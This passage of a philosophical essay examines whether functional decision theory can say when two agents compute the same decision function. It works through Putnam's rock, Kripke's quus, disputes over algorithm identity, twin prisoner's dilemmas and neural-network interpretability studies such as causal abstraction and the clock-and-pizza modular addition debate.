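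Philosophers do not all agree that Chalmers solved the problem. Sprevak credits him with great progress but argues that his account is not general enough, leaves important relations unclear and fails to block the triviality arguments. Even so, Chalmers's reply helps FDT considerably, because it gives a reason, independent of decision theory, to deny that the rock is anything like Fiona's twin.

### What would change in the rock?

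Applying FDT directly to the rock gives another reason. Suppose that Fiona takes one box and that someone uses Putnam's recipe to match seven minutes of a rock's history with seven stages of her deliberation. The set s7 corresponds to the last stage, the output "one box". FDT requires Fiona to suppose that her function returns "two boxes". What should she then suppose about the rock?

One answer is that Fiona should suppose nothing new about the rock. Whoever wrote the mapping based it on the rock's actual history, and had to know how her deliberation went before labeling the states. If it had gone differently, the same rock would have served just as well, with "two boxes" written beside s7. The mapping covers only the states the rock actually went through, and none of them stands for "two boxes", so it gives no information about what the rock would have been like if her function had returned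 that act. By contrast, someone can decide how to read the printout of the predictor's simulation before it runs, and then learn from it what Fiona will do. Nobody can learn this from the rock, because the reader needs to know Fiona's choice to know what the rock's states stand for.

A critic can reply that a mapping is a mathematical object, which exists whether or not anyone would have chosen it, so Fiona should hold it fixed while she varies her output. If the rock computes her function under this mapping, and her function returns "two boxes", then the rock must end up in a state that stands for "two boxes". The laws of physics rule out this change in the rock, but they also rule out a working simulation printing anything different on the same input, and Fiona has to suppose that the simulation does when she follows FDT.

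But a mapping that she holds fixed has to include some state for "two boxes", and the rock was never in one, so whoever writes the mapping must make one up. One person could choose a state in which the rock is a degree warmer than it really was at 12:06, and another could choose one in which it is a degree cooler. Both mappings fit the rock's actual history, and nothing in that history favours either. If Fiona holds both fixed, she must suppose that the rock is warmer and cooler at once when she sets her output to "two boxes". Her graph can't represent this, because it gives each variable downstream of her output one value or one set of probabilities.

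So Fiona cannot hold every mapping fixed, and choosing one would be arbitrary. The critic's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who combines FDT with the simple mapping account. If the existence of a mapping is enough for an arrow, Fiona cannot even draw her graph, let alone get advice from it. The defender must therefore require more than a mapping.

Chalmers's condition gives Fiona a reason to draw an arrow to the simulation but no reason to draw one to the rock, and it doesn't require anyone to imagine false mathematics. Suppose the transparent box had held $2,000,000 instead of $1,000. Fiona would have taken both boxes, and a good simulation, given a description of the new situation, would have printed "two boxes". The rock would have gone on as before. These are ordinary facts about possible situations, and an engineer could check the one about the simulation by running it again.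 They don't supply the theory of counterpossibles that FDT lacks.

The clock and dial show that this test needs care. A critic could work out both of Fiona's deliberations in advance, then label the states at dial setting 1 with her deliberation for $1,000 and those at setting 2 with her deliberation for $2,000,000. Then, if the dial had been at 2, the object would have finished in a state labelled "two boxes". Yet if Fiona held these labels fixed and supposed that she takes both boxes when she sees only $1,000, she might have to suppose that a scratch on a rock was somewhere else. Only the requirement that states have parts, or another requirement with the same effect, rules this object out.

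### When the economy is the rock

An arrow to a rock would seldom affect Fiona's choice anyway, because the rock's state adds the same value to both options unless she cares about its temperature. The US economy, MacAskill's example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, is a harder case because people do care about it. He thinks that if part of the economy happened to be isomorphic with Fiona's algorithm, supposing that she chose differently would probably change the value of the outcome in a way that is clearly irrelevant to what she should do.

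Let e1 be the dollar value to Fiona of the state of the economy supposing she takes one box, and let e2 be its value supposing she takes both. She now compares $990,000 + e1 with $11,000 + e2, so under FDT, she should take both boxes if e2 exceeds e1 by more than $979,000. If a mapping pairs "two boxes" with a boom that would make her a few million dollars, she should take both, even though the boxes and the predictor are unchanged.

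How worrying this is depends on what "isomorphic" means. Suppose an economist has matched some past price movements to the stages of Fiona's deliberation, as Putnam did with the rock. The mapping can be extended equally well to pair "two boxes" with a boom or with a slump. Fiona has no more reason to draw an arrow here than she had with the rock. Even if she gave a small probability to a real dependence, she would have no reason to expect a boom rather than a slump of the same size. The two possibilities would cancel out, and taking one box would still be better by $979,000.

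But suppose the economy really has the right structure. Its parts correspond to the parts of Fiona's deliberation, they affect one another in the same way, and with different inputs they would have changed as hers would. This would be an astonishing coincidence, but a defender of FDT can't dismiss the case for that reason, because Yudkowsky and Soares say that calculators built independently on opposite sides of the universe depend on the same function. If some industry computed Fiona's decision function on her present input, watching it would be as good a way to forecast her choice as running the simulation. A defender of FDT should then accept the arrow and deny that the change in the economy is irrelevant. The resulting advice would be strange, but that is to be expected in such a strange situation.

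The weak point in this reply is the phrase "on her present input". The simulation's input describes Fiona's situation because the predictor studied Fiona and entered the findings. No similar process connects Fiona's beliefs to the economy. A defender could require such a causal connection, which would exclude the economy, but it might also exclude the distant calculators, whose users never had any contact with one another. Without that requirement, something else must make a pattern of prices count as a description of a woman facing two boxes. Chalmers says there will generally be further restrictions on how inputs and outputs may be mapped, but does not discuss them. Accounts that add mechanism or meaning to the mapping are attempts to specify these restrictions.

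Even with rocks excluded, Fiona also computes several functions. Chalmers expects a brain to implement many automata, depending on which part we consider and in how much detail. Oron Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, even allow one physical system to implement different complex automata at the same time. It didn't matter that the predictor's machine computes several functions, because Fiona only had to find hers among them. But she has to decide which of her own functions to treat as the one whose output she sets, and another person may share one of them without sharing the rest.

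## How alike must two agents be to count as running the same function?

Suppose philosophers agree on a rule that excludes rocks, walls and scratched dials, and everyone describes Fiona in terms of ordinary beliefs, reasons and acts. She plays a prisoner's dilemma against Nadia, an old friend. Nadia also follows FDT, has the same goals and thinks in the same way, but unlike Fiona, she has forgotten the year they met. Whether Nadia computes Fiona's decision function depends on how detailed a description of the two women is. Several levels of detail are reasonable, and Nadia matches Fiona at only some of them.

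### Four grains

We can call the amount of detail the grain of a description. The table lists four grains, from the coarsest to the finest.

| Grain | What two agents must share | A pair that matches at this grain but not at the next |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The same choice on the present problem | Fiona, if she cooperates, and a man who cooperates with everybody |
| Input-output table | The same choice for every set of beliefs, goals and observations | Two agents who always choose alike but compare their options by different methods |
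| Steps | The same procedure, stage by stage | Two programs that differ only in the names of their variables |
| Program text | The same instructions, symbol for symbol | None |

Computer scientists face the same choice when they ask what an algorithm is. Noson Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (2006) describes two extremes, which are to count every program as its own algorithm or to count two programs as the same whenever they perform the same operation. Most people want something in between. Mergesort sorts small piles and merges them, while quicksort picks one item, separates the smaller items from the larger ones and repeats. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) treats them as two algorithms for one function, but says there is "something subjective" about when two programs are essentially the same. *Execution traces and reduction sequences*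 (2023) proposes defining an algorithm by the traces its runs leave. Under that definition, two differently written programs for the function that returns a true-or-false input unchanged express the same algorithm.

The fact that two players act alike is not enough to justify an arrow in Fiona's graph. If she cooperates with the man who cooperates with everybody, their acts match, but he would still cooperate if she defected, and she would gain $1,000 by defecting. So under FDT she should defect against him. An arrow requires that whatever produces the other player's act also produces hers. To establish that, we have to look at how the two players would act on other inputs, or at the steps that lead to their acts.

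### Plus and quus

Input-output tables give a precise standard for when two mathematical functions are the same, but it is harder to say which function a person or machine computes. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic points out that all the person's earlier sums also fit a function Kripke calls "quus", which agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and returns 5 otherwise. If the person had always meant quus by "plus", the answer should have been 5.

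A finite record of answers fits many functions even when the numerals have their usual meanings, so this argument doesn't need a strange mapping, as Putnam's proof does. Chalmers's requirement, that a description must also hold for what the system would have done, rules out quus here, since the person would have answered 125 if someone had asked earlier. But Kripke argues that people's dispositions don't settle the matter either, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in and people are disposed to make mistakes. Machines have the same limits. A calculator with an eight-digit display shows an error for 99,999,999 + 1. We could say that it computes addition and fails on this sum, or that it flawlessly computes a function that agrees with addition only up to eight digits.

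Fiona and Nadia may have agreed on every problem they have ever faced and still have decision functions that differ on this one. But a difference on some remote problem may not matter to the present one. Suppose one calculator adds, another computes quus, and someone gives both 7 and 5. They compute different functions, so by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition their behaviours do not depend on a common one. Yet both must show 12, because they follow the same rule for small numbers. A defender of FDT could sensibly compare only the parts of the functions that bear on the present problem.

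This raises a difficulty that Wolfgang Schwarz describes in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose that FDT in fact returns B for one problem and B′ for another, and Fiona supposes that it returns A for the first. May she still assume that it returns B′ for the second? If not, Schwarz points out, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different kind of problem. But if she may always hold the rest of the table fixed, she treats every entry as a separate function, and then it matters a great deal which entries she shares with Nadia.

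### Sorting exam papers

Critics of FDT often speak of "the same algorithm", which suggests comparing the agents' steps instead. In a discussion published in 2001, the logician Richard Shore asked for a precise relation that would hold between two programs when they express the same algorithm, not merely when they compute the same function. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no such relation exists.

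One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The modern version uses division. For 30 and 12, the remainder of 30 divided by 12 is 6, and 6 divides 12, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version was closer to repeated subtraction: 30 − 12 = 18, then 18 − 12 = 6, then 12 − 6 = 6, and the method stops because the two numbers are equal. Subtraction is slower, and a child who hasn't learned division can do it, so one could argue that these are different algorithms. Yet mathematicians call both of them the Euclidean algorithm. If someone programs both versions on a simple machine that writes the number five as five strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions no longer differ.

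Blass and colleagues think that whether two algorithms count as the same depends mainly on what someone wants them for. Suppose one program needs the output of another. It can store the whole output, which is fast but takes up memory, or recompute each character as needed, which is slow but takes up very little. Someone short of memory would call these different algorithms, while someone with plenty would treat the difference as a detail. A mathematician who uses an algorithm in a proof cares about the idea behind it and may ignore speed. Blass and colleagues conclude that an all-purpose notion of "the same algorithm" is "pie in the sky".

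The problem remains even when we consider one person with one purpose. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inspection, and merging the stacks in pairs. If he has 64 papers and begins with 64 stacks of one, this is mergesort. If he begins with a single stack of 64, it is insertion sort, which most people consider a different algorithm. He could also begin with stacks of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, and choosing one size over the next seems to be a matter of convenience. So each method may count as the same algorithm as its neighbour, although the first and the last do not count as the same. An equivalence relation can't behave like this because it must be transitive, meaning that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C.

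We can imagine a similar line of agents, each of whom deliberates almost exactly like the agent beside her. If a match in steps is what justifies an arrow, Fiona should cooperate with her neighbour and defect against the agent at the far end. Somewhere along the line, then, a trivial difference in method must change what Fiona should do. MacAskill complained that FDT has sharp boundaries of this kind, and if Blass and colleagues are right, the notion of an algorithm doesn't determine where they lie.

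A defender of FDT can reasonably reply that the theory never required two agents to follow the same steps. Yudkowsky and Soares allow their calculators to differ in design, and all of Blass's methods return the same sorted pile. But small changes in how people deliberate, unlike changes in how they sort, usually affect the output. A person who uses a different shortcut will reach a different decision on at least some problems, so their input-output table will be slightly different too.

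### One variable for each state of mind

Equation (4) seems to give a precise answer. Fiona sets the variable ⌜FDT(P, G, x)⌝, the output of FDT given her beliefs P, her graph G and her observations x. Nadia has forgotten a date, so her beliefs are P′, and her act comes from ⌜FDT(P′, G, x)⌝. On this strict reading, the two women compute different variables because they apply the same general procedure to different inputs, like one calculator adding 6288 + 1048 and another adding 6288 + 1049. If the graph has no arrow from Fiona's variable to Nadia's, applying the "do" operator to Fiona's variable doesn't change Nadia's act, and Fiona gains $1,000 by defecting. Even a perfect copy of Fiona would compute a different variable if the copy's room had different wallpaper, because the copy would have observed something different.

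Yudkowsky and Soares themselves use the strict reading when they discuss the smoking lesion. They give Fiona two possible sets of preferences. She values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't. They say these correspond to two decision functions, and that when Fiona sets the output of one, the probability that the other returns "smoke" doesn't change.

Yudkowsky and Soares are much less strict elsewhere in the same paper. In one example, ten agents can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each will receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents will vote because each knows that the others "will reason symmetrically". In another, Fiona goes to the gym this week because she faces a similar decision next week, and if there are "no relevant differences" between the two decisions, she should expect to make both in the same way. But the ten voters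 have different memories, and by next week Fiona will have observed another week of her life. These differences are presumably not relevant, but equation (4) takes in everything an agent believes and provides no way to judge which differences are relevant.

Perhaps Fiona could draw an arrow from her variable to Nadia's. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, a post on LessWrong, argues against a similar move. Someone clones an agent, randomly makes one of the pair a guard and the other an inmate, and has them play a prisoner's dilemma in which the guard always does slightly better. If both cooperate, the inmate receives 3 and the guard 4. If both defect, the inmate receives −1 and the guard 0. Each knows her own role, so their observations differ and they compute different variables. The post argues that neither variable can depend on the other, because a function can consistently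 return one act for guards and another for inmates. It wouldn't help if both variables depended on some earlier calculation, because "do" cuts the arrows into the variable it sets. Both clones therefore defect.

A commenter replied that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer another version of FDT, which they mention only in footnotes. In that version, an agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation. The clones then share one variable, and setting it to "cooperate in either role" gives them payoffs of 3 and 4. The post's author accepted this and added a correction.

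The policy version would also help Fiona if she and Nadia began with the same beliefs and later saw different things, since Nadia's memory lapse could then count as a difference in what she has observed. But the variable's name still includes P and G, so the two women compute different variables if they began with different beliefs or if one of them likes money slightly more. The policy version makes the strict reading less demanding but leaves open which of the remaining differences matter.

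### Like father, like son

We could instead read the theory broadly, so that two agents compute the same function if both follow FDT and face the same kind of problem. Schwarz reads it this way when he writes that if FDT recommended taking both boxes, "any FDT agent throughout history" would take both.

He objects to the consequences with a case called Procreation. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is certain that they would make him miserable, but he would much rather have a miserable life than none. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, there is a good chance that the man would never have been born. FDT therefore recommends that he have children and be miserable.

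Suppose that a childless life is worth 100 to him, a miserable life with children 10 and never existing 0. Suppose also that his father would almost certainly have followed the same advice. If FDT recommends having children, he gets 10. If it recommends against having them, and this leaves him a 5% chance of existing, his expected value is 5. A CDT agent in his position reasons that he already exists, so he has no children and enjoys a life worth 100.

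On the strict reading, this argument fails. The father had different beliefs and saw different things, so he computed a different variable, and the son can hold the father's decision fixed. But by the same reasoning, Fiona should defect against Nadia. A defender who wants Fiona to cooperate and the son to remain childless has to find a relevant difference between the friend and the father, but Schwarz stipulates that the father faced the same choice. Pointing out that the son knows he exists wouldn't help, because Yudkowsky and Soares hold that in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent who can see the million in box B should still take only that box. Their reason is that box B would probably have been empty if her function had returned "two boxes".

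They could accept the advice in Procreation for the same reason. Someone who finds their answer to the transparent boxes reasonable may not mind that advice, but it gives everyone else a reason to doubt that two people's choices depend on one function just because both people follow the same theory.

### How confident must Fiona be?

Fiona might not need to choose between the readings if she can assign them probabilities. Let q be her credence in the shared description, on which she and Nadia compute the same function. If it is correct, they act alike, and Fiona gets $1,000,000 by cooperating and $1,000 by defecting. If it isn't, Nadia's act is independent of hers. Let r be the probability that Nadia cooperates in that case. The expected values are

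cooperate: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × r × $1,000,000

defect: q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × (r × $1,000,000 + $1,000).

Subtracting the second from the first leaves q × $1,000,000 − $1,000. Defecting against an independent opponent is better by $1,000 whatever she does, so r drops out. Cooperating is therefore better whenever q exceeds 0.001. For example, if Fiona has a 1 in 500 chance of sharing a function with Nadia, cooperating is better by $1,000 in expectation.

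This threshold is so low because the dilemma offers an enormous reward for mutual cooperation and a tiny one for betrayal. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, T is the temptation payoff for a sole defector, R the reward when both cooperate, P the punishment when both defect (not to be confused with Fiona's beliefs), and S the sucker's payoff for a sole cooperator. The encyclopedia uses these numbers only to rank the outcomes, but here they must also measure how much better one outcome is than another. Cooperating is better if

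q × (R − P) > (1 − q) × [ r × (T − R) + (1 − r) × (P − S) ].

| Game | T, R, P, S | Cooperating is better if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Twin payoffs | $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000, $0 | 0.001 |
| Evenly spaced payoffs | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.5 |
| Inmate against guard | 5, 3, −1, −5 | between 1/3 and 1/2, depending on r |

With evenly spaced payoffs, Fiona gains 1 by cooperating if the function is shared and loses 1 if it isn't, so she cooperates only if she thinks sharing is more likely than not. The inmate's threshold depends on r, because defecting gains her 2 against a cooperative guard and 4 against one who defects. In these more ordinary games, the choice of description could easily change what Fiona does. The published case for FDT instead uses payoffs that make her cooperate even if she is almost certain she and her opponent are not really twins.

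### What could the credence be about?

Sometimes q has a clear meaning because there is a fact for Fiona to be uncertain about. If she doesn't know whether Nadia remembers the date, and everything else about them matches, then q on the strict reading is the probability that Nadia remembers it.

But suppose Fiona knows every relevant fact about her friend Nadia, including the forgotten date and each step in Nadia's reasoning. Then q is 0 on the strict reading and 1 on a looser reading that ignores the date. If Fiona still answers "one half", she can't be uncertain about Nadia. She might be uncertain which reading belongs to the correct version of FDT, as someone might be uncertain whether CDT or EDT is correct. That would make sense if one of the readings were correct. But if no fact makes either reading correct, as MacAskill argues, then q isn't a probability that anything is true.

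In *Notes on can you control the past*, Nate Soares argues for splitting decision problems into cases. He observes that CDT, EDT and theories like FDT all agree on how to combine the case in which a predictor is accurate with the case in which she is not, so they must disagree about what to do in one of the cases. Our calculation has the same form. But an accurate prediction and an inaccurate one are different ways the world could be, whereas once Fiona knows everything about Nadia, "she shares my function" and "she doesn't" describe the same world at two levels of detail, so there are no separate cases to combine.

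Fiona could still do the calculation if she used q as a weight for how much importance she gives each description. But this doesn't answer the objection, because her act would then depend on a number that no fact constrains. With the twin payoffs, an agent who chose a weight of 0.002 would cooperate and one who chose 0.0005 would defect, and neither would have made a mistake.

### Realistic twins

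Sylvester Kollin argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* that FDT agents will almost never be twins in the required sense. Real agents lack the computing power to carry out FDT's calculation in full, so they estimate expected values from random samples, or use rules of thumb for problems that are too hard to solve. Two agents will probably take different shortcuts. Kollin represents their approximations as separate variables in the graph that each depend on the ideal theory but not on each other. When an agent sets the output of her own approximation, the other player's act doesn't change, so she should defect.

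Kollin compares this with a CDT agent cooperating with her copy. If two physically identical people count as one agent, her choice is also her copy's choice, so she should cooperate. Nobody considers this a point in CDT's favour, because a slight difference in colour between their rooms would end the cooperation. Kollin thinks FDT's cooperation is nearly as fragile. Soares and Levinstein say that an agent can rely on an opponent who runs "a close approximation" of her algorithm, but Kollin says they don't explain why an approximation would be enough.

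Newcomb's problem may turn out differently. If the predictor models the agent's own approximation, the prediction depends on that approximation, and Kollin thinks there is a good argument for taking one box. If the predictor is only a very good psychologist, an FDT agent might take both boxes.

Kollin considers the reply that two agents have some probability of using exactly the same approximation, which would make q an ordinary probability about their methods. The reply works in principle, but Kollin says there are so many approximations, perhaps infinitely many, that q would be too small, though the post gives no figure. With the twin payoffs, 2,000 equally likely methods would make q 0.0005, and defecting would be better by $500. But methods aren't equally likely. If one person in ten used the same standard textbook shortcut, two strangers would both use it one time in a hundred, and FDT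 would recommend cooperation. Kollin answers this kind of suggestion by saying that the shared method would have to be implausibly precise, and that an agent with more computing power would have no reason to use a weaker agent's shortcut.

Another reply is that approximations matter only in hard problems. A bare prisoner's dilemma is easy, and both players may do exactly what the ideal theory recommends there. Kollin answers that the players would have to agree on exactly which problems are easy. This answer treats a variable in the graph as a whole table of situations and acts, so that a difference in a single entry makes it a different variable. In equation (4), however, the variable is the output for one input, so two players who both get this problem right needn't agree about any other. The strict reading still separates them if their beliefs differ, but that isn't the obstacle Kollin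 describes.

Kollin's solution is to replace the "do" operator with conditional probability. An agent would then ask how likely the other player is to cooperate given that her own approximation returns "cooperate". Because both approximations derive from the same ideal, one output is evidence about the other, and if the correlation is strong enough she should cooperate. This version needs only a degree of correlation between the two functions, so it doesn't matter whether they are identical. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar version in a footnote, but say that nobody has defined the necessary conditional probabilities for logical sentences that are false. Kollin's version would also remove some of the difference between FDT and EDT, since FDT was meant to ignore merely statistical correlations. This doesn't worry Kollin, who finds the smoking lesion an unpersuasive reason to prefer FDT.

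A commenter on the post objects that Kollin takes the rules for logical variables "a little too seriously". The commenter argues that people add such variables to a causal model to predict what will happen when they decide, and that agents who care about different things may reasonably build different models. On this view, Fiona may use one variable for both herself and Nadia if that makes for a good model. This avoids Kollin's conclusion by giving up the idea that an agent's software determines which variables belong in her graph.

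In notes that are not a reply to Kollin, Soares suggests a way to keep that idea, since two players need to share only the part of their thinking that makes the decision. For example, one person might use a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331, while another checks whether 1331 is prime and does the same division as one step. Soares thinks an agent can deliberately reduce a problem to a simple, abstract form, so that her personal history doesn't affect the answer. If Fiona and Nadia both reduce their dilemma to the four payoffs and the fact that they reason alike, the forgotten date never enters the calculation. They could then use different shortcuts elsewhere and still share the variable that matters. Kollin could ask why we should expect both women to reduce the problem in the same way, but that question is about what happens inside their heads, and someone who could look there might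 be able to answer it.

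## Can experiments show which algorithm a neural network runs?

An artificial neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit combines the numbers from the layer before it into a new number, its activation, and training adjusts how much weight the unit gives each of those numbers. Nobody writes the algorithm that a trained network runs, so researchers try to work it out from the activations. They have far better access to the network than anyone has to Fiona's brain, because they can read every activation and change any of them. If there are facts about the steps by which a physical system computes something, a neural network is a good place to look for them.

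### Swapping activations between runs

The main test comes from a theory called causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this theory to make Chalmers's account of implementation more exact. On this account, a system implements an algorithm if groups of the system's parts can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing the parts has effects corresponding to those of changing the variables.

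One of their examples is a function of four digits, each 0 or 1. It returns 1 if the first two digits match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. An obvious algorithm stores whether the first two match in a variable B1 and whether the last two match in B2, then compares B1 and B2. Geiger and colleagues describe a thirteen-unit network that computes this function. One pair of its units has equal activations exactly when the first two digits match, and another pair does the same for the last two. So we map the first pair of units to B1 and the second pair to B2.

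To test this mapping, we run the network on 0010. B1 is "yes", B2 is "no", and the output stands for 0. Then we run it on 1000, where B1 is "no". We copy the activations of the first pair from the second run into the first run and let the rest of the network run as usual. According to the algorithm, B1 and B2 are now both "no", so the output should change to 1, and it does. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. They repeat it for many pairs of inputs and count how often the network's output matches the algorithm's.

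Like Chalmers's condition, the test concerns what a system would do, so matching the trace of one run is not enough to pass. But using the test requires assuming what the inputs and outputs mean, so it can help only with the steps between them. For example, no swap inside MacAskill's foreign calculator would show how to read its minus sign.

Even there, the result depends on how researchers divide the system into variables. Geiger and colleagues describe another model that works out B1, then gets the final answer from all four digits in a single step. It has no variable for B2, but B1 and the final answer together determine B2, so a reversible re-description of the model's variables turns it into the algorithm with two comparisons. Under the new description, "changing B1 alone" means changing two of the old variables at once. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) likewise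 uses reversible re-descriptions to carry an abstraction from one version of a network to another. Whether the two models run the same algorithm therefore depends on which re-descriptions we allow.

### A mapping that does the task itself

Researchers have to allow some re-description of a network's activations, because networks often spread one piece of information over many units. They usually allow only linear mappings, which in effect rotate the space of activations until each variable has its own set of directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, and under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that performs the task.

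The result depends mainly on two of the assumptions. The first is that no layer loses information about the input, so a layer's activations always identify the input they came from. The second is that, for every possible output, each layer has some set of activations that would produce it. Roughly, an arbitrarily complicated mapping can therefore identify the inputs behind a swap, look up the output that the algorithm predicts, and select activations that produce it. (The other assumptions are that the inputs are countable, that the algorithm's variables can be matched to the order of the network's layers, and that the network performs the task.) Whoever builds such a mapping has to know all the answers beforehand, as Putnam did with his rock. Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting.

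They then checked whether a computer could find such mappings in practice. One experiment used the same double comparison, with lists of four numbers in place of the digits. Its three-layer network was right more than 99% of the time. With linear mappings, the algorithm with two separate comparisons fitted the third layer much worse than the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept the comparisons. With non-linear mappings, that algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, and so did an algorithm that makes only the first comparison separately. An algorithm that copies the first item and does everything else in one step scored about 50% with every kind of mapping, probably because the mappings were still too simple. Even an untrained network with random weights scored over 80% with the most complex mapping.

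The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of language models. The models had to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The algorithm uses the order of the names to choose the answer, Juana. Only the two largest of the four models learned the task, but non-linear mappings fitted the algorithm to all four, and did so perfectly when the weights were random. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but the most complex mapping scored nearly 100% on that model throughout training. Linear mappings came close to that score only at the end.

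A language model with random weights can't work out who got the mango, so its perfect score on the test can't mean that it runs an algorithm for doing so. The mapping computes the answer instead. This shows that the test gives false positives when the mapping is unrestricted, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about which algorithm a network runs. We can call these results false only because we know that the untrained model doesn't compute the function.

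A critic can answer that this fact is about which function is computed, not the steps used to compute it. The trained network in the first experiment computes its function, but two algorithms fit the network almost perfectly, and we can't tell from its outputs which of them it runs, if either.

One way to choose is to fix the mapping and test it on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it scored low. Someone who used that mapping to read a predictor's simulation would learn little about people the mapping hadn't been fitted on. The test isn't decisive, though, because complex mappings did work on new data in their other experiments, and the researchers don't know why.

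### How many explanations fit one small network?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether simple mappings would leave a single algorithm, using a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. Several algorithms compute XOR from simpler logical operations. For example, one checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

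Their first method was to look for parts of the network, called circuits, that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85, and then looked for ways to label each unit in a circuit with a logical operation that fits its activations. They found 535.8 labellings per circuit on average, or 45,543 altogether, not counting those that merely swap 0 and 1. Their second method was to start from two candidate algorithms and use interchange interventions to look for places in the network where each might be implemented. They found 159 mappings with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

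Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had just one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

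These numbers overstate the disagreement about algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A network with spare units may contain several working copies of one algorithm, in which case each explanation that identifies a copy is correct. But duplicate copies can't explain why a single circuit can be labelled in different ways, or why both candidate algorithms get perfect scores. Complicated mappings can't explain these results either, since each label only sorts a unit's activations into those that stand for 0 and those that stand for 1.

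This is better evidence of indeterminacy than the results with random weights, but only about which steps the network takes. All 45,543 explanations agree that the network computes XOR, so the result is a problem only for a version of FDT in which running the same algorithm requires taking the same steps. Networks would very easily count as running the same algorithm if they had to share only one explanation, and hardly ever if all their explanations had to match.

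### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have disagreed about whether different networks follow the same steps when they add numbers around a circle, as people do when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12, so that 58 + 3 = 2. They concluded in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that networks with slightly different designs learned different algorithms.

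Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers around a circle. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs and reads off the number at the resulting angle. This requires multiplication, which a network can do with attention, a component that lets one input affect how much weight another receives. The Pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint between the two inputs, inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from which pair of opposite "pizza slices" contains the midpoint. This requires only absolute values. However, the midpoint doesn't determine the sum when the inputs are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A network that uses the Pizza algorithm should therefore give less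 confident answers when its inputs are nearly opposite.

Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a network whose attention was constant. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how independent a network's confidence in the right answer is of the distance between its inputs. This network scored 0.17, while one with ordinary, learned attention scored 0.85. The output's responses to small changes in each of the two inputs were 99% similar in the first network and 33% similar in the second. When they isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the first network's outputs, and the Clock formula accounted for about 75%.

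McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both kinds of network run a single, more abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each unit responds to a group of candidate answers that includes the right one, and the network finds the answer where the groups overlap. The groups are only approximate, because 59 is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits can carry out this algorithm very differently. They compare the circuits to two programs that search a network of links in the same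 order but store their lists differently.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the circuits differ as Zhong and colleagues thought. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained networks and found that the first-layer activations of the supposed Clock network formed the same disc as those of the Pizza network. They also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which inputs activated each unit most strongly. On a measure where 0 means no difference, the networks with constant and learned attention were 0.024 apart, while each was about 0.1 from a simpler design that adds its inputs directly. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

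| What the description keeps | Networks with constant attention and with learned attention |
|---|---|
| The answer to each sum | Same |
| The plan of overlapping groups | Same, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| The shape that the first-layer activations form | Same, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| How confidence depends on the distance between inputs | Different in degree: 0.17 and 0.85 in Zhong and colleagues' two examples |
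| The individual weights | Different |

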